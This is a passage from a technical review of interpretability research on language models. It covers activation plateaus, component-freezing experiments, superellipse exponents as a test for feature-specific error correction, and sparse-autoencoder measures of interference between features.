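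However, rotating an activation by 45 degrees also reduces its original component by 29 percent, the same reduction that normalisation causes after a perpendicular injection as long as the activation. To change only the disturbance, the experimenter has to add it directly and freeze the normalisation layers by reusing the divisors from the unmodified run. All other readings then keep their size. But later layers receive longer inputs than they did in training, so freezing is safest with small injections.

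### Activation plateaus in GPT-2

Most published experiments have measured how the whole later network responds to a disturbance, rather than how one component does. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, tested a prediction from the theory of superposition. If a network computes with overlapping features, it should need some form of error correction to stop interference from growing from layer to layer, so small disturbances should have little effect on the output.

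In one experiment, researchers rotated residual stream activations near the start of GPT-2 small, at the last token of ten-token texts, and measured the change in the next-token probabilities. When the activation came from a real text, the predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, which moved the activation by 68 percent of its own length. This range of tolerance is called an activation plateau. Activations drawn from a normal distribution had no such plateau.

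Heimersheim and Mendel also expected plateaus to end sooner along feature directions, since a network must still respond to real features. In place of feature directions, they used directions from the starting activation to the activations of other texts, each of which they thought would combine a couple of hundred features. The network's predictions changed sooner in these directions than towards random activations.

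Lee and Heimersheim identified a flaw in this comparison later that year. The direction from one activation to another is the second minus the first, so every step along it also removed part of the starting activation. They replaced these directions with differences between two other activations, which do not contain the starting activation. Across about 2 million tokens, the new directions had less effect than the old ones, and the difference between real and random activations almost disappeared. In September 2024, Heimersheim added a note to the original post saying he was less confident in the result on sensitive directions.

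This correction also affects later work that used the old kind of direction. Giglemiani and colleagues moved real activations towards several kinds of target and recorded where the late-layer response rose most steeply. The average distance to that point was 20.6 for real targets and 26.2 for random ones, with their artificial activations in between. Each of those directions included the negative of the starting activation, so part of the gap may have the same cause. The correction affects their separate finding about plateaus less, because that finding compares different starting points and moves all of them towards random activations.

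The choice of response measure can also hide a plateau. Giglemiani and colleagues used the distance between late-layer activations because curves based on next-token probabilities tended to obscure the flat part. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim first tried a single threshold for the end of a plateau, but some directions were up to 70 times as responsive as others, at least when measured by next-token probabilities. The weakest directions never reached the threshold and the strongest crossed it almost immediately, so the researchers set a separate threshold for each pair of directions.

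Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus*, studied where in the network plateaus arise. They used GPT-2 Large and pairs of texts that differ only in the last word, such as "The house was big" and "The house was in". They gradually moved the activation at that word from one text's value to the other's and measured how close the activations in later layers were to those of each text. For some pairs, the later activations stayed near those of one text and then switched abruptly to those of the other, while for other pairs they changed at a fairly constant rate. The plateaus became flatter with each additional layer between the disturbance and the measurement, so they are unlikely to result only from how the model turns its last activations into probabilities.

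Adjacent layers in GPT-2 do not consistently oppose each other, so a network can have plateaus without that form of cancellation.

### Plateaus without superposition

A reader of Heimersheim and Mendel's post objected that plateaus would occur even without superposition. A well-trained model should give similar answers to similar inputs, and slightly different versions of a text produce slightly different activations. If the model handles all of them correctly, its output cannot change much around any real activation. Training does not require this stability around activations that never occur in practice, which would also explain the contrast between real and random starting points.

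Heimersheim replied that some kind of error correction was still needed to explain the results, though not necessarily the kind that theories of superposition describe. The objection explains why training would favour a tolerant network, but not what mechanism makes it tolerant. That reply is reasonable, but it leaves open whether the errors being corrected come from overlapping features, which is what matters most for the interference-suppression hypothesis. A network might correct errors to cope with variation in wording, and the same plateau would appear whether or not its features overlapped.

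Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that real activations may occupy only a small region of the space, and that the network may push any small departure back towards that region, whichever feature direction it follows. Finlayson and colleagues found signs of such a return in Llama 3.1 8B. They inserted artificial activations at various layers and measured how their length changed at each later layer. Real activations usually grow a little with each layer, whereas artificial ones with realistic statistics tended to shrink at first and then gradually approached the normal rate of growth.

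Their results also complicate the contrast between real and random activations that Heimersheim and Mendel reported. Finlayson and colleagues measured how fast a layer's output changes as its input rotates, and found regions of slow change around both real and artificial activations. However, a region of rapid change separated any two real activations, and this barrier was mostly missing between artificial ones. The barrier was higher between a real pair than between an artificial pair in 94 to almost 100 percent of comparisons, depending on the model. The two studies used different models, layers and methods, so their results do not directly contradict each other, but a flat response around one activation is weaker evidence that the activation is natural than it seemed in 2024.

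The barriers can also separate categories the model needs for its task. Finlayson and colleagues found distinct low-change regions for English, Chinese and Greek. When they moved English activations into the Chinese region by a distance chosen for each token, the model produced Chinese characters slightly more often than with the best fixed distance (77.9 versus 74.8 percent on new kinds of text). A network may form plateaus only because it has to decide which language to write in.

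A more specific test would be whether disturbances along feature directions end plateaus sooner than disturbances along mixtures of those directions, as Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim report. The most direct test of the objection is a control network with a dimension for every feature, so that features don't overlap. If plateaus exist to correct interference, they should be much weaker in that network.

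### Freezing a component

A plateau reflects the combined effect of everything in the network between the injection and the measurement. To find out what one component contributes, the experimenter can freeze it. They save the component's output from an unmodified run, inject the disturbance in a second run, and replace the component's new output with the saved one. The component still supplies its usual output but can no longer respond to the disturbance. Ablation would remove the usual output as well as the response, which could make later components fail for lack of an input they need.

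Freezing the component shows whether what it writes, which the coefficient measures, makes any difference to the later network. If the component was suppressing the disturbance, the late response should be larger when the component is frozen. In the example with a coefficient of 0.8, the rest of the network receives 0.06 of the disturbance normally and 0.30 with the component frozen, so the late response is five times as large if later layers respond in proportion. If the late response is about the same in both runs, either later components can remove the remaining disturbance themselves or nothing downstream was sensitive to it.

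Shinkle and Heimersheim applied a version of this test to GPT-2 Large, freezing all attention blocks at once and, separately, all MLP blocks. They froze each block by replacing its output with its average over the steps from one text to the other. Freezing attention changed the curves only slightly, but freezing the MLPs eliminated the plateaus, so the plateaus require the MLPs to respond to the changing input.

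They also considered whether normalisation might cause the plateaus. A variant of the model without normalisation layers had almost the same plateaus. However, its makers had removed those layers from a trained model and then trained it further, so its MLPs may have taken over a role that normalisation had played. In the ordinary model, the residual stream vector became shorter near the boundary between plateaus, so normalisation would magnify any further change there. Normalisation may therefore contribute to plateaus in models that have it.

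The MLP result is weaker evidence for suppression than it may appear, partly because of how Shinkle and Heimersheim measured closeness. With A and B as the late activations for the two texts and x as the one in between, they used

‖x − A‖ / (‖x − A‖ + ‖x − B‖)

This ratio can fall without any cancellation. If a disturbance moves the activation 1 unit from A towards B, and the two are 10 units apart, the ratio is 0.1. If later layers leave the disturbance unchanged but push A and B 50 units apart, the ratio drops to 0.02, and the curve looks much flatter. Shinkle and Heimersheim did find that the MLPs were most sensitive at the boundary, and that this sensitivity multiplied over successive layers. To distinguish cancellation within a plateau from expansion between plateaus, the experimenter has to report the absolute size of the disturbance at each layer, with and without the freeze.

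Freezing every MLP also removes most of the network's nonlinear processing, including any that the task needs. Testing a claim about one component requires freezing that component alone, and the effect may be small even when the plateau is pronounced. If each of 30 layers removed 10 percent of the disturbance that reached it, 4.2 percent would survive, and freezing one layer would raise this only to 4.7 percent. Later components may also compensate for the frozen one, as they do after ablation, so experimenters should freeze groups of components as well as single ones.

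The same comparison is also needed on inputs where the feature is really present. If the component is a filter, freezing it should let much more of an injected false reading through but barely change how the later network responds to the real feature. If freezing increases both responses by the same factor, the component was reducing the network's sensitivity in general.

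## Testing whether a model treats feature directions differently from other directions

A plateau shows that a network tolerates small disturbances. A network that removes cross-talk must also be selective, because it still has to respond to real features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call this selective tolerance feature-specific error correction, and in June 2026 they published a test for it on six language models.

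### Why a mixture should have less effect

The prediction comes from theoretical work by Hänni and colleagues on networks that compute new features from overlapping old ones. Because the old features overlap, these networks have to keep interference from building up across layers.

A filter that reacts only to the overall size of a disturbance cannot distinguish interference from a real feature. Suppose 100 features, nearly at right angles to one another, each receive a false reading of 0.1. Together these make a vector of length about √(100 × 0.1²) = 1, the same as one real feature at full strength. A filter that acts on each reading separately can distinguish the two, because each false reading is 0.1 and the real one is 1.

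A network with such a filter should therefore respond more to a vector along one feature than to an equally long vector split between several. For example, a vector of length 1 halfway between two perpendicular features has a projection of only 0.71 onto each. If each feature had a threshold of 1, this equal mixture would need a length of 1.41 to cross it, compared with 1 for a vector along a single feature.

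This test is better controlled than Heimersheim and Mendel's 2024 comparison with random directions, because the mixture contains only the two directions being tested.

### Finding the edge of the plateau

The main experiments use Google's Gemma-2-9B. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim take the layer 2 activation at the last token of a five-token web text and rotate it towards a chosen direction without changing its length. At each angle, they run the rest of the model and measure how far the residual stream at the second-to-last layer has moved from its undisturbed value. They repeat this for 30 texts and take the median.

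The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest angle at which the median response exceeds a threshold. For each pair of directions, the threshold is half the smaller of their two largest responses, so both directions are certain to reach it.

They then make the two directions perpendicular to the activation and to each other, and mix them:

u(φ) = cos(φ) u₁ + sin(φ) u₂

The disturbance points along the first direction at φ = 0° and along the second at φ = 90°. At φ = 45° it is an equal mixture of the two. Each φ has its own plateau-breaking angle.

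Making two directions perpendicular distorts them if they overlap strongly, so the analysis keeps only pairs with a cosine below 0.1 in absolute value. At that limit, the adjusted direction is still more than 99 percent aligned with the original. The 33 contrastive directions cover 14 concepts (such as wealth, tense and honesty), 10 natural languages and 9 programming languages. Each language direction contrasts English prompts with their translations or with equivalent code. The 33 directions form 528 pairs, of which 318 pass the filter.

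To summarise the angles in one number, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim model the response to a disturbance v as

R(v) = F(Σᵢ wᵢ |uᵢ · v|^p)

The uᵢ are the privileged directions, each weight wᵢ is the network's sensitivity to uᵢ, and F converts the sum into a response. The exponent p controls how much one large reading counts compared with several smaller ones. If the readings on all but two of the directions are negligible, the sum reduces to two terms.

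Rotating the activation by an angle α moves it sideways by sin α times its length. The plateau breaks when the sum reaches some fixed value. Let α₁ and α₂ be the plateau-breaking angles along the two pure directions. They determine the two weights, and the activation's length and the unknown fixed value cancel:

(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)^p + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)^p = 1

If x and y stand for the two expressions in brackets, the formula becomes x^p + y^p = 1, the equation of a superellipse. The curve is a diamond at p = 1 and a circle at p = 2, and it approaches a square as p grows. The formula divides each axis by its own plateau-breaking angle, so a difference in sensitivity between the two directions does not affect p. For the wealth and gender directions, the best fit was p = 2.40, and the measured points were on average 1.2 percent away from the curve.

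### Why an exponent of 2 favours no direction

At p = 2, the boundary is the circle x² + y² = 1, so a mixture breaks the plateau at the same normalised distance as a pure direction. Rotating the axes would leave the equation unchanged, so no one could tell from the measurements which two directions the experimenter had started with.

The same limit applies to the whole space. With p = 2, the sum inside F becomes

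Σᵢ wᵢ (uᵢ · v)² = vᵀAv, where A = Σᵢ wᵢ uᵢuᵢᵀ

A quadratic response cannot be more sensitive to every feature than to every mixture of features. The matrix A has at most as many nonzero eigenvalues as the residual stream has dimensions, however many features contribute to it. If its eigenvalues are all equal, the network is equally sensitive in every direction. This is true of the pentagon, where the squares of the five readings add up to 2.5 for any input of length 1. If the eigenvalues differ, some mixtures have more effect than some features. For example, with two perpendicular features of weights 4 and 1, an equal mixture produces a response of 2.5, while the weaker feature produces 1.

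A higher exponent gives more weight to concentrated readings. At p = 4, a single reading of 1 adds 1 to the sum, while two readings of 0.71 add only 0.25 each.

The equal mixture in normalised coordinates shows how p translates into the size of the effect. At this point x = y, so 2x^p = 1 and x = 2^(−1/p). Its distance from the centre is √2 × 2^(−1/p), which is 1.00 at p = 2, about 1.06 at p = 2.42, and 1.41 in the limit of fully independent thresholds.

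### Exponents in language models

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested three kinds of candidate feature direction in Gemma-2-9B: the contrastive directions, the decoder vectors of the 33 SAE features most active on a sample of short web texts, and directions found with MELBO. MELBO, a method by Mack and Turner, searches for a direction along which a disturbance of fixed size changes a later layer as much as possible. It needs no labelled prompts, and adding the directions it finds often changes the model's behavior in a recognisable way.

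The comparison directions were uniformly random directions, averages of differences between randomly paired activations, and the directions along which real activations vary most, found by principal component analysis (PCA). The last column of the table converts each mean exponent into the extra distance an equal mixture needs to break the plateau.

| Directions | Mean p | 95% interval | Median p | Extra distance for an equal mixture |
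|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 2.30 | 6.2% |
| SAE | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 2.19 | 4.3% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 2.16 | 3.3% |
| Random differences | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 2.02 | 0.8% |
| PCA | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 1.97 | 0.5% |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 2.02 | 0.5% |

The comparison between contrastive and random-difference directions is the most informative, because they differ only in whether the paired texts share a concept. Their intervals are well apart, but the effect is small. A network in which every feature had an independent threshold would require 41 percent extra distance, while Gemma-2-9B requires about 6 percent.

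The MELBO result is weaker evidence because its interval almost reaches 2 and overlaps the interval for random differences. MELBO also selects directions that have more effect than their neighbours, so a mixture of two of them is likely to have less effect whatever they represent. An exponent above 2 for these directions suggests that the network's sensitivity has several separate peaks, but the peaks need not be features.

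The contrastive result is unlikely to depend on one model or one choice of settings. It held in five other models, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1, Mistral, Aya Expanse and Yi families, with between 1.7 and 9 billion parameters. It also held with disturbances at layers 5, 10 and 20, earlier measurement layers, halved and doubled thresholds, addition instead of rotation, other token positions, and starting texts from English and Chinese Wikipedia or from computer code. Measuring the response by cosine distance or by the change in next-token probabilities gave similar exponents. The mean exponent stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 across all these variations.

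Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also rotated the contrastive directions step by step towards random ones. Across 40 pairs, the median exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to about 2.0. This makes it less likely that the high exponents come from a few unusual directions, but the start and end of the rotation largely repeat the comparison in the table.

### A check with planted features

Researchers cannot verify that the candidate directions in a language model are features, so Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim applied the method to a small denoising network with planted features. The network has 1,024 neurons and 4, 8 or 16 times as many features. The exponent was between 3 and 3.4 along the true feature directions, and it fell to 2 as the researchers rotated the directions towards random ones.

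In one example with 8,192 features, a disturbance along a single feature ended the plateau at a length of 4.1 to 4.3. A disturbance along an equal mixture of features ended it at 4.70, and one in a random direction ended it at 5.93. The mixture required a disturbance about 12 percent longer than a single feature did, twice the difference in Gemma-2-9B.

The exponent was highest in the network with the most features per neuron, as one would expect if it reflects how the network handles overlap. But the experimenters retuned the network for each ratio of features to neurons, so the retuning may also have affected the exponent.

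In the same check, candidate directions that only roughly matched the true features, with a cosine of about 0.8, gave exponents of 2.3 to 2.6. These are close to the values for contrastive directions in language models. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim conclude that the approximate median for contrastive directions, 2.3, is probably a lower bound on the exponent for a language model's true features. They put little weight on the exact numbers because the toy network has only two layers and an unusual activation function.

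A rough calculation supports the idea that the fit underestimates the true exponent. Suppose 40,960 equally sensitive features point in random directions in a stream of 4,096 dimensions. A vector of length 1 along one feature has a reading of about 1/64 on each of the others. Raised to the power 2.3, these readings add up to about 3.2, more than the 1 that the feature itself contributes. The formula for two directions assumes that this total is negligible, which would be true at an exponent of 4, where it is below 0.01. When the total is not negligible, it adds about the same amount in every direction, which makes the boundary rounder and moves the fitted exponent towards 2.

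The denoising network is a positive control. Its designers built it to remove noise from features, so it shows that the test can detect feature-specific error correction where it exists. A negative control would be a network whose features don't overlap, to see whether the exponent can exceed 2 there as well.

### Other ways to get an exponent above 2

A model can probably treat feature directions differently from other directions without suppressing interference. For example, a network could have a separate dimension for every feature and read each one through a ReLU with a negative bias. Each feature would then have an independent threshold, and the boundary would approach a square, although there is no cross-talk to remove. The thresholds might exist because the task requires a decision about each feature.

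Other task computations lower the exponent. The Eiffel Tower neuron responds when its two readings, x and y, sum to more than 1. A disturbance along one word's direction must reach length 1 to activate the neuron, but an equal mixture of the two needs a length of only 0.71, with a reading of 0.5 on each. The boundary is the straight line x + y = 1, which corresponds to p = 1. An exponent measured over a whole network averages over many such effects, so it doesn't show how much of the selectivity serves to suppress interference.

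Nineteen of the 33 contrastive directions represent languages, and a model has to write in one language or another. A vector halfway between French and Haskell may have little effect simply because it does not go far enough towards either. Fitting the 14 semantic concepts separately would show how much of the result depends on the model having to output a single language.

The two general explanations for plateaus, learned robustness and a return to the region (or manifold) of normal activations, could apply here too. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim reply to the robustness explanation that their main result does not depend on what causes plateaus, since the network treats candidate features differently from the controls. This is a fair defence of the claim that some directions are privileged, but it does not justify inferring error correction from that claim.

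The exponent could rise because the perturbed activation returns to the region of normal activations, even if the network does not treat features as fixed directions. A contrastive direction leads from one kind of real text to another, so a large enough step along it may end near a normal activation. A mixture of two concepts may lead further from the region, and the network might keep correcting the activation for longer. The random-difference control does not rule this out, because an average of 30 unrelated differences does not lead towards any particular kind of text. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim accept that this account would broadly fit their observations.

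A single pair of directions can also give a high exponent for purely geometric reasons. Suppose the later network were linear, and the changes that the two directions cause at the late layer had a cosine of −0.11. The changes would partly cancel in a mixture, so the equal mixture would break the plateau at a distance of 1/√(1 − 0.11) = 1.06. The true boundary would be a tilted ellipse, but for φ between 0 and 90 degrees it would differ from a superellipse with p = 2.42 by only about 1 percent, so a good superellipse fit cannot rule out this explanation.

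Reversing one of the two directions would distinguish a tilted ellipse from a true superellipse, because the exponent would fall below 2 for a tilted ellipse but stay the same for a superellipse. Tilt is unlikely to explain the average over 318 pairs, because most of the cosines would have to be negative. The language directions all subtract English, so the cosines between their effects are more likely to be positive, which would lower the exponent.

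The exponent describes how sensitivity varies with direction. Even a reliable exponent above 2 would not measure suppression, because F cancels out of the fit. If the response were exactly (x^p + y^p)^(1/p), doubling a disturbance would double the response at every size. The network would then have no plateau and would remove no part of a small disturbance, yet p could still be 2.42. The experimenter still needs the suppression coefficient to find out how much of a small false reading survives.

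Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim concluded that an exponent p above 2 seems to be necessary for a feature but not sufficient. In preliminary experiments that they have not published in full, they searched for directions that maximise p and found directions with high exponents that did not otherwise behave like features.

### From the whole stack to one component

The exponent for Gemma-2-9B describes all the computation between layer 2 and layer 40. It could come from one component, all of them together, or an interaction between components.

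*In search of natural features*, a 2026 blog post that builds on this work, measures one component, the layer 6 MLP in a version of GPT-2 small without normalisation. Each direction's score is how strongly the MLP amplifies a small change along it when the direction's reading is already high, minus the amplification when the reading is low. Equivalently, the score is the suppression coefficient for weak readings minus the one for strong readings. A component that removed weak false readings and preserved true ones would score above zero.

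Random directions scored about zero, the activations of real texts scored higher, and SAE features scored higher still. In one comparison, features for specific properties averaged 0.10 and those for broader properties averaged 0.14. These results are some evidence that the MLP treats weak and strong readings of features differently. They do not show that the weak readings were false, since a feature that is present but faint would also give a weak reading.

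The author searched for the highest-scoring directions from more than 100,000 starting points, and the searches ended at the same four directions. Two were associated with the word "the" and with whitespace, and the other two with the continuation of unfinished words and with abstract nouns. The author currently guesses that most such maxima do not behave like features in the usual sense, which agrees with what Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found when they maximised p. The results are preliminary, from about a week of work, and the author warns that the main directions of variation in the data may explain part of the pattern.

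The post also includes an informal attempt to draw plateau boundaries for pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring directions in GPT-2 XL. Some of the boundaries curved inwards, which a superellipse with an exponent p above 2 never does. An experimenter should therefore check the boundary's shape before relying on a fitted p.

Neither study measures what one component contributes to p, and nobody appears to have published such a measurement. An experimenter could combine the superellipse fit with the freezing test in *Activation plateaus*, freezing the component and measuring every plateau-breaking angle again. If the component makes the network more selective, freezing it should move p towards 2. Ablation would be less suitable, because it could push the starting activation off its plateau before the experimenter adds any disturbance.

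A lower exponent after freezing the component would not be enough to show that it suppresses anything, because it may have been amplifying features instead. Suppose that in the intact model, pure directions break the plateau at a distance of 1.00 and equal mixtures at 1.06. If the component had been suppressing mixtures, freezing it might lower the mixture distance to 1.00 without changing the pure distance. If it had been amplifying features, freezing it might instead raise the pure distance to 1.06 without changing the mixture distance. The exponent falls to 2 in both cases because the fit divides by the pure distances. The experimenter therefore has to report the angles as well and keep the intact model's threshold.

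Freezing every MLP at once would reveal little about what they do. In GPT-2 Large, it removed the plateaus. A network without most of its nonlinear processing is likely to have a close-to-quadratic response, with p near 2, regardless of what its MLPs normally do.

Freezing a single layer may have too small an effect to detect. If the 38 layers between the disturbance and the measurement contributed equally to the 6.2 percent extra distance, freezing one would reduce it by about 0.16 percentage points and lower the exponent from 2.42 to 2.41. The 95 percent interval for the mean is 0.33 wide. Comparing each pair of directions before and after freezing would remove much of the variation between pairs. The experimenter could also freeze blocks of several layers first, then divide any block that lowers the exponent more than other blocks of the same size.

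## Measuring interference with the features of a sparse autoencoder

Injection shows how a network responds to false readings that the experimenter creates. Finding out how much interference occurs on ordinary text, and whether a component reduces it, requires measuring many features at once. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) makes this possible by estimating the activity of each of its thousands of features at every token. However, some of the resulting measurements depend more on the SAE than on the network.

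### Overlap and co-activation

The simplest measure of interference is the cosine between two features' decoder vectors. Researchers often summarise a dictionary by its largest cosine or its average squared cosine. Neither summary accounts for when the features are active. For example, the decoder vectors for Portuguese poetry and an obscure error message might have a cosine of 0.6, but if no text contains both, neither feature distorts the other's measured activation while the other is present.

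Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, proposed a measure that includes activity. Let d be a decoder vector of length 1 and z the activation that the SAE assigns to a feature. The effective interference between features *i* and *j* is

Iᵢⱼ = (dᵢ · dⱼ) E[zᵢ zⱼ] = ρᵢⱼ × πᵢⱼ × Mᵢⱼ

where E is the average over the data. The overlap ρ is the cosine between the decoder vectors. The co-activation frequency π is the share of inputs on which both features are active, and the conditional magnitude M is the average product of their activations on those inputs.

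Suppose the features in one pair have an overlap of 0.6 but are active together on only 0.1 percent of inputs, while those in another pair have an overlap of 0.1 and are active together on 20 percent. If M is 1 for both pairs, the first pair's effective interference is 0.6 × 0.001 × 1 = 0.0006 and the second's is 0.1 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.02, so the pair with less overlap interferes about 33 times as much.

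An average can also hide rare, strong interactions. A third pair with an overlap of 0.1 might be active together on 0.2 percent of inputs, with both activations at 10. Its effective interference is also 0.02, but the interaction is 100 times as strong on the few inputs where it occurs. Costa and Tolooshams therefore recommend looking at the three factors as well as their product.

The product comes from the squared length of the SAE's reconstruction, which equals the sum of the features' squared lengths plus two cross-terms for every pair. In the pentagon, activating the features at 0 and 72 degrees gives a squared length of 2 + 2 × 0.31 = 2.62. Activating those at 0 and 144 degrees gives 2 − 2 × 0.81 = 0.38. Costa and Tolooshams call interactions that increase the squared length constructive and those that reduce it destructive.

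For a whole dictionary, the positive total is the sum of all the positive cross-terms divided by the average squared length of the reconstruction. The negative total is calculated the same way from the negative cross-terms. If half of the inputs activate the first pentagon pair and half activate the second, the positive total is 0.21, the negative total is −0.54, and their sum, the net total, is −0.33. A net total near zero could mean that there is little interference or that large positive and negative parts cancel.

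Costa and Tolooshams warn that the sign does not show whether an interaction helps or harms, because it describes how two parts of the reconstruction combine, while the reconstruction error also depends on how well the result matches the original activation. The pentagon has the same ambiguity: the overlap between two neighbours strengthens both true readings when both features are active but creates a false reading when only one is.

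Effective interference also omits what Gurnee and colleagues call alternating interference, which occurs when only one of two features is active. The product of their activations is then zero, even if the absent feature has a false reading of 0.31 that the SAE has discarded. The measure does cover simultaneous interference, which occurs when both features are active. A component that works like the pentagon's threshold removes alternating interference, so the experimenter also needs to measure the readings of absent features.

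### Cross-talk in one direction

Each SAE feature has an encoder vector w and a decoder vector d. The SAE projects the activation onto w, adds a bias, and keeps the result if it is large enough. The cross-talk from feature *j* to feature *i* is wᵢ · dⱼ, the amount one unit of feature *j* adds to the projection for feature *i*. It can differ from the cross-talk from *i* to *j*, whereas the cosine between the two decoder vectors is the same in both directions.

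Two features can overlap in the decoder without cross-talk between them. If the encoder vectors in the pentagon equal the decoder vectors, the feature at 72 degrees adds 0.31 to the reading at 0 degrees. Pointing the encoder vector for the feature at 0 degrees towards −18 degrees, with a length of 1.05, reduces this cross-talk to zero and keeps the feature's true reading at 1.00. However, the feature at 288 degrees then adds 0.62 to the reading, twice as much as before, so the change is worthwhile only if that feature is rarely active.

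Directional cross-talk matches the false readings that a filter should remove more closely than effective interference does, because it applies whether or not the receiving feature is present. But it describes what the SAE's encoder reads, and the network's later layers may read the same feature along a different direction and pick up more or less cross-talk.

### The same activations through different SAEs

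Costa and Tolooshams trained SAEs on the 768-dimensional residual stream after layer 8 of Pythia-160M. Each SAE had 16,384 features, of which about 40 were active per token. They used four established designs (TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka), which differ mainly in how they choose the active features or organise the dictionary. Within each design they varied the encoder. The strictest encoder had no bias and was "tied", so each encoder vector equalled its decoder vector. Looser versions added a bias, let the encoder vectors change length, or trained the encoder vectors separately.

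In the tied SAEs, features that were often and strongly active together had decoder overlaps near zero or below it. Costa and Tolooshams explain this by showing that, without any other adjustment, a tied encoder can reproduce the right activations only if features that are active together are orthogonal. Features that are rarely active together have little need to be orthogonal. During training, the geometric measure (average squared overlap across the whole dictionary) rose, while squared effective interference fell from its peak.

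The looser SAEs kept more positive overlap and dealt with the cross-talk in other ways. A bias subtracted roughly the average cross-talk that each feature received, but because the bias was fixed, it could not match the cross-talk on every input. When encoder vectors could change length, they tended to be shorter for features that received positive cross-talk on average, which reduced both true and false readings. Separately trained encoders kept cross-talk close to zero between the pairs of features that were most active together, even when the features' decoder vectors overlapped.

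These choices changed the totals considerably. With separate encoders, the magnitudes of the positive and negative totals added up to roughly 40 to 50 percent of the reconstruction's squared length, and the net total was about 15 to 25 percent. In the tied SAEs, the positive and negative parts largely cancelled. All of these SAEs learned from the same network activations, so the differences came from the SAEs themselves. Other researchers' SAEs for Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B also showed substantial effective interference, generally more than Costa and Tolooshams found in their own.

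Co-activation frequency also depends on the number of features. If an SAE activates k of its p features at random on each token, the average pair is active together with frequency k(k − 1) / (p(p − 1)). This is about 6 in a million for 40 features out of 16,384, and doubling the dictionary size cuts it to about a quarter. Measured averages followed this formula closely. Activating more features per token raised the co-activation frequency but lowered the conditional magnitude, and the total showed no consistent trend.

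Retraining an SAE from a different random start also changed its dictionary. Costa and Tolooshams matched each feature to its closest counterpart in another run. The average cosine similarity between matched features was 0.43 to 0.71, depending on the design, and only 3 to 25 percent of features had a counterpart with a similarity above 0.9. The overall patterns were stable across three runs, so a total for the whole dictionary is more trustworthy than a claim about one pair of features.

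### Counting effective features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, measured how many features share a layer without comparing their directions. They add up each SAE feature's activation over a sample and divide by the total for all features, which gives each feature a share p. The effective number of features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

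F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Four equally active features give F = 4. If one feature has 70 percent of the activity and the other three have 10 percent each, F is about 2.6. Dividing F by the layer's number of neurons gives a measure of superposition, and a value above 1 means the layer represents more effective features than it has neurons.

To validate the count, Bereska and colleagues trained 100 toy networks that compress 20 features into five neurons, varying how often the features are active. They then trained an SAE on each network's activations, as they would have to for a real network. The SAE counts had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values calculated from the toy networks' weights. This supports using the count to rank networks by their degree of superposition, but it does not validate the absolute number. Bereska and colleagues recommend comparing only measurements made with identical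 SAE settings.

A larger dictionary can split a feature into several narrower ones. On an artificial task with a limited number of meaningful features, the number of features found levelled off as the dictionary grew if the sparsity penalty was strong enough, but kept growing if the penalty was weak.

The count is of limited use for detecting a filter because it does not measure cross-talk. Suppose each input activates one of the five pentagon features, and all five are active equally often. If an SAE counts every positive reading as activity, the five features have equal shares and F is 5. A threshold that removes every false reading leaves the shares equal, so F is still 5. The count can also fall for unrelated reasons, such as training with dropout, which switches off random neurons and reduced the count by up to half in small networks. Bereska and colleagues suggest that each feature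 then occupies several neurons as a safeguard, leaving room for fewer features.

### Whether overlap predicts causal effects

All of these measures describe activations, and a large overlap might not affect the model's output if later layers don't use it. Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) tested this in Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small in *Signal in the Noise*. They selected pairs of SAE features with unrelated descriptions, added one feature's direction to the activations, and measured whether the next-token predictions shifted towards words associated with the other. The predictions did shift, and they shifted more for pairs with higher cosine similarity. This relationship held after controlling for similarity between the descriptions, although the effect was weaker in GPT-2 Small.

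This is evidence that overlap can carry a disturbance through to the output and that later components do not remove all of it. But the experimenters chose the strength of each intervention to get a clear effect without disrupting the output too much, and a filter that removes small false readings might not remove large ones. They also added the feature's direction themselves, so the experiments did not measure how often the two features occur together. The results therefore support the overlap factor ρ and leave the other two factors of effective interference untested.

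Some of the overlap may also reflect real relationships that the descriptions miss. Gong and colleagues asked a language model to compare feature pairs whose descriptions were equally dissimilar and judge which pair was more closely related. It chose the pair with more overlap more often than chance.

Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, reduced the overlap instead. They trained SAEs with different penalties on overlap between decoder vectors, inserted each one after layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B so all information passed through it, and then adapted the model to it. In maths problems, they replaced the feature for one first name with the feature for another name or word. They report that SAEs with less overlap made these swaps more isolated, so the model changed the name and still solved the problem. Without swaps, accuracy on a standard set of maths problems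 was similar for all penalties.

Their theory gives an upper bound on the side effects of changing one feature. The part of the bound due to the change grows with the sum of that feature's squared overlaps with all other features, so many small overlaps can matter as much as one large one. For example, a thousand overlaps of 0.02 add 0.40 to the sum, while a single overlap of 0.6 adds 0.36. The bound assumes a linear readout with no later component that removes cross-talk, so a network with such a component could have smaller side effects than a network without one at the same overlap.

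### Measuring before and after a component

To test one component, the experimenter can measure interference in the residual stream just before the component writes to it, just after, and just after with the component ablated. The difference between the first two measurements includes the effects of everything else that writes between those points, such as other heads in the same layer. Comparing the second and third measurements isolates the component's share. If nothing else writes between those points, setting the component's output to zero just restores the earlier stream, so the third measurement is informative only at a later layer. There it shows whether the reduction in interference lasts, although later components may compensate for the ablation.

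All three measurements need to use the same SAE. If the experimenter trained a separate one for each, differences due to random initialization could be larger than the component's effect. The same problem arises when comparing checkpoints from a training run. The training data should include activations from all three conditions, because otherwise the SAE will reconstruct some of them better than others.

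With a fixed dictionary, the overlap and directional cross-talk between any two features are constant, so effective interference can change only through co-activation frequency or conditional magnitude. If a component reduced interference by moving two features' directions apart, the measured overlap would not fall, and the change might appear as reconstruction error or as activity in other features.

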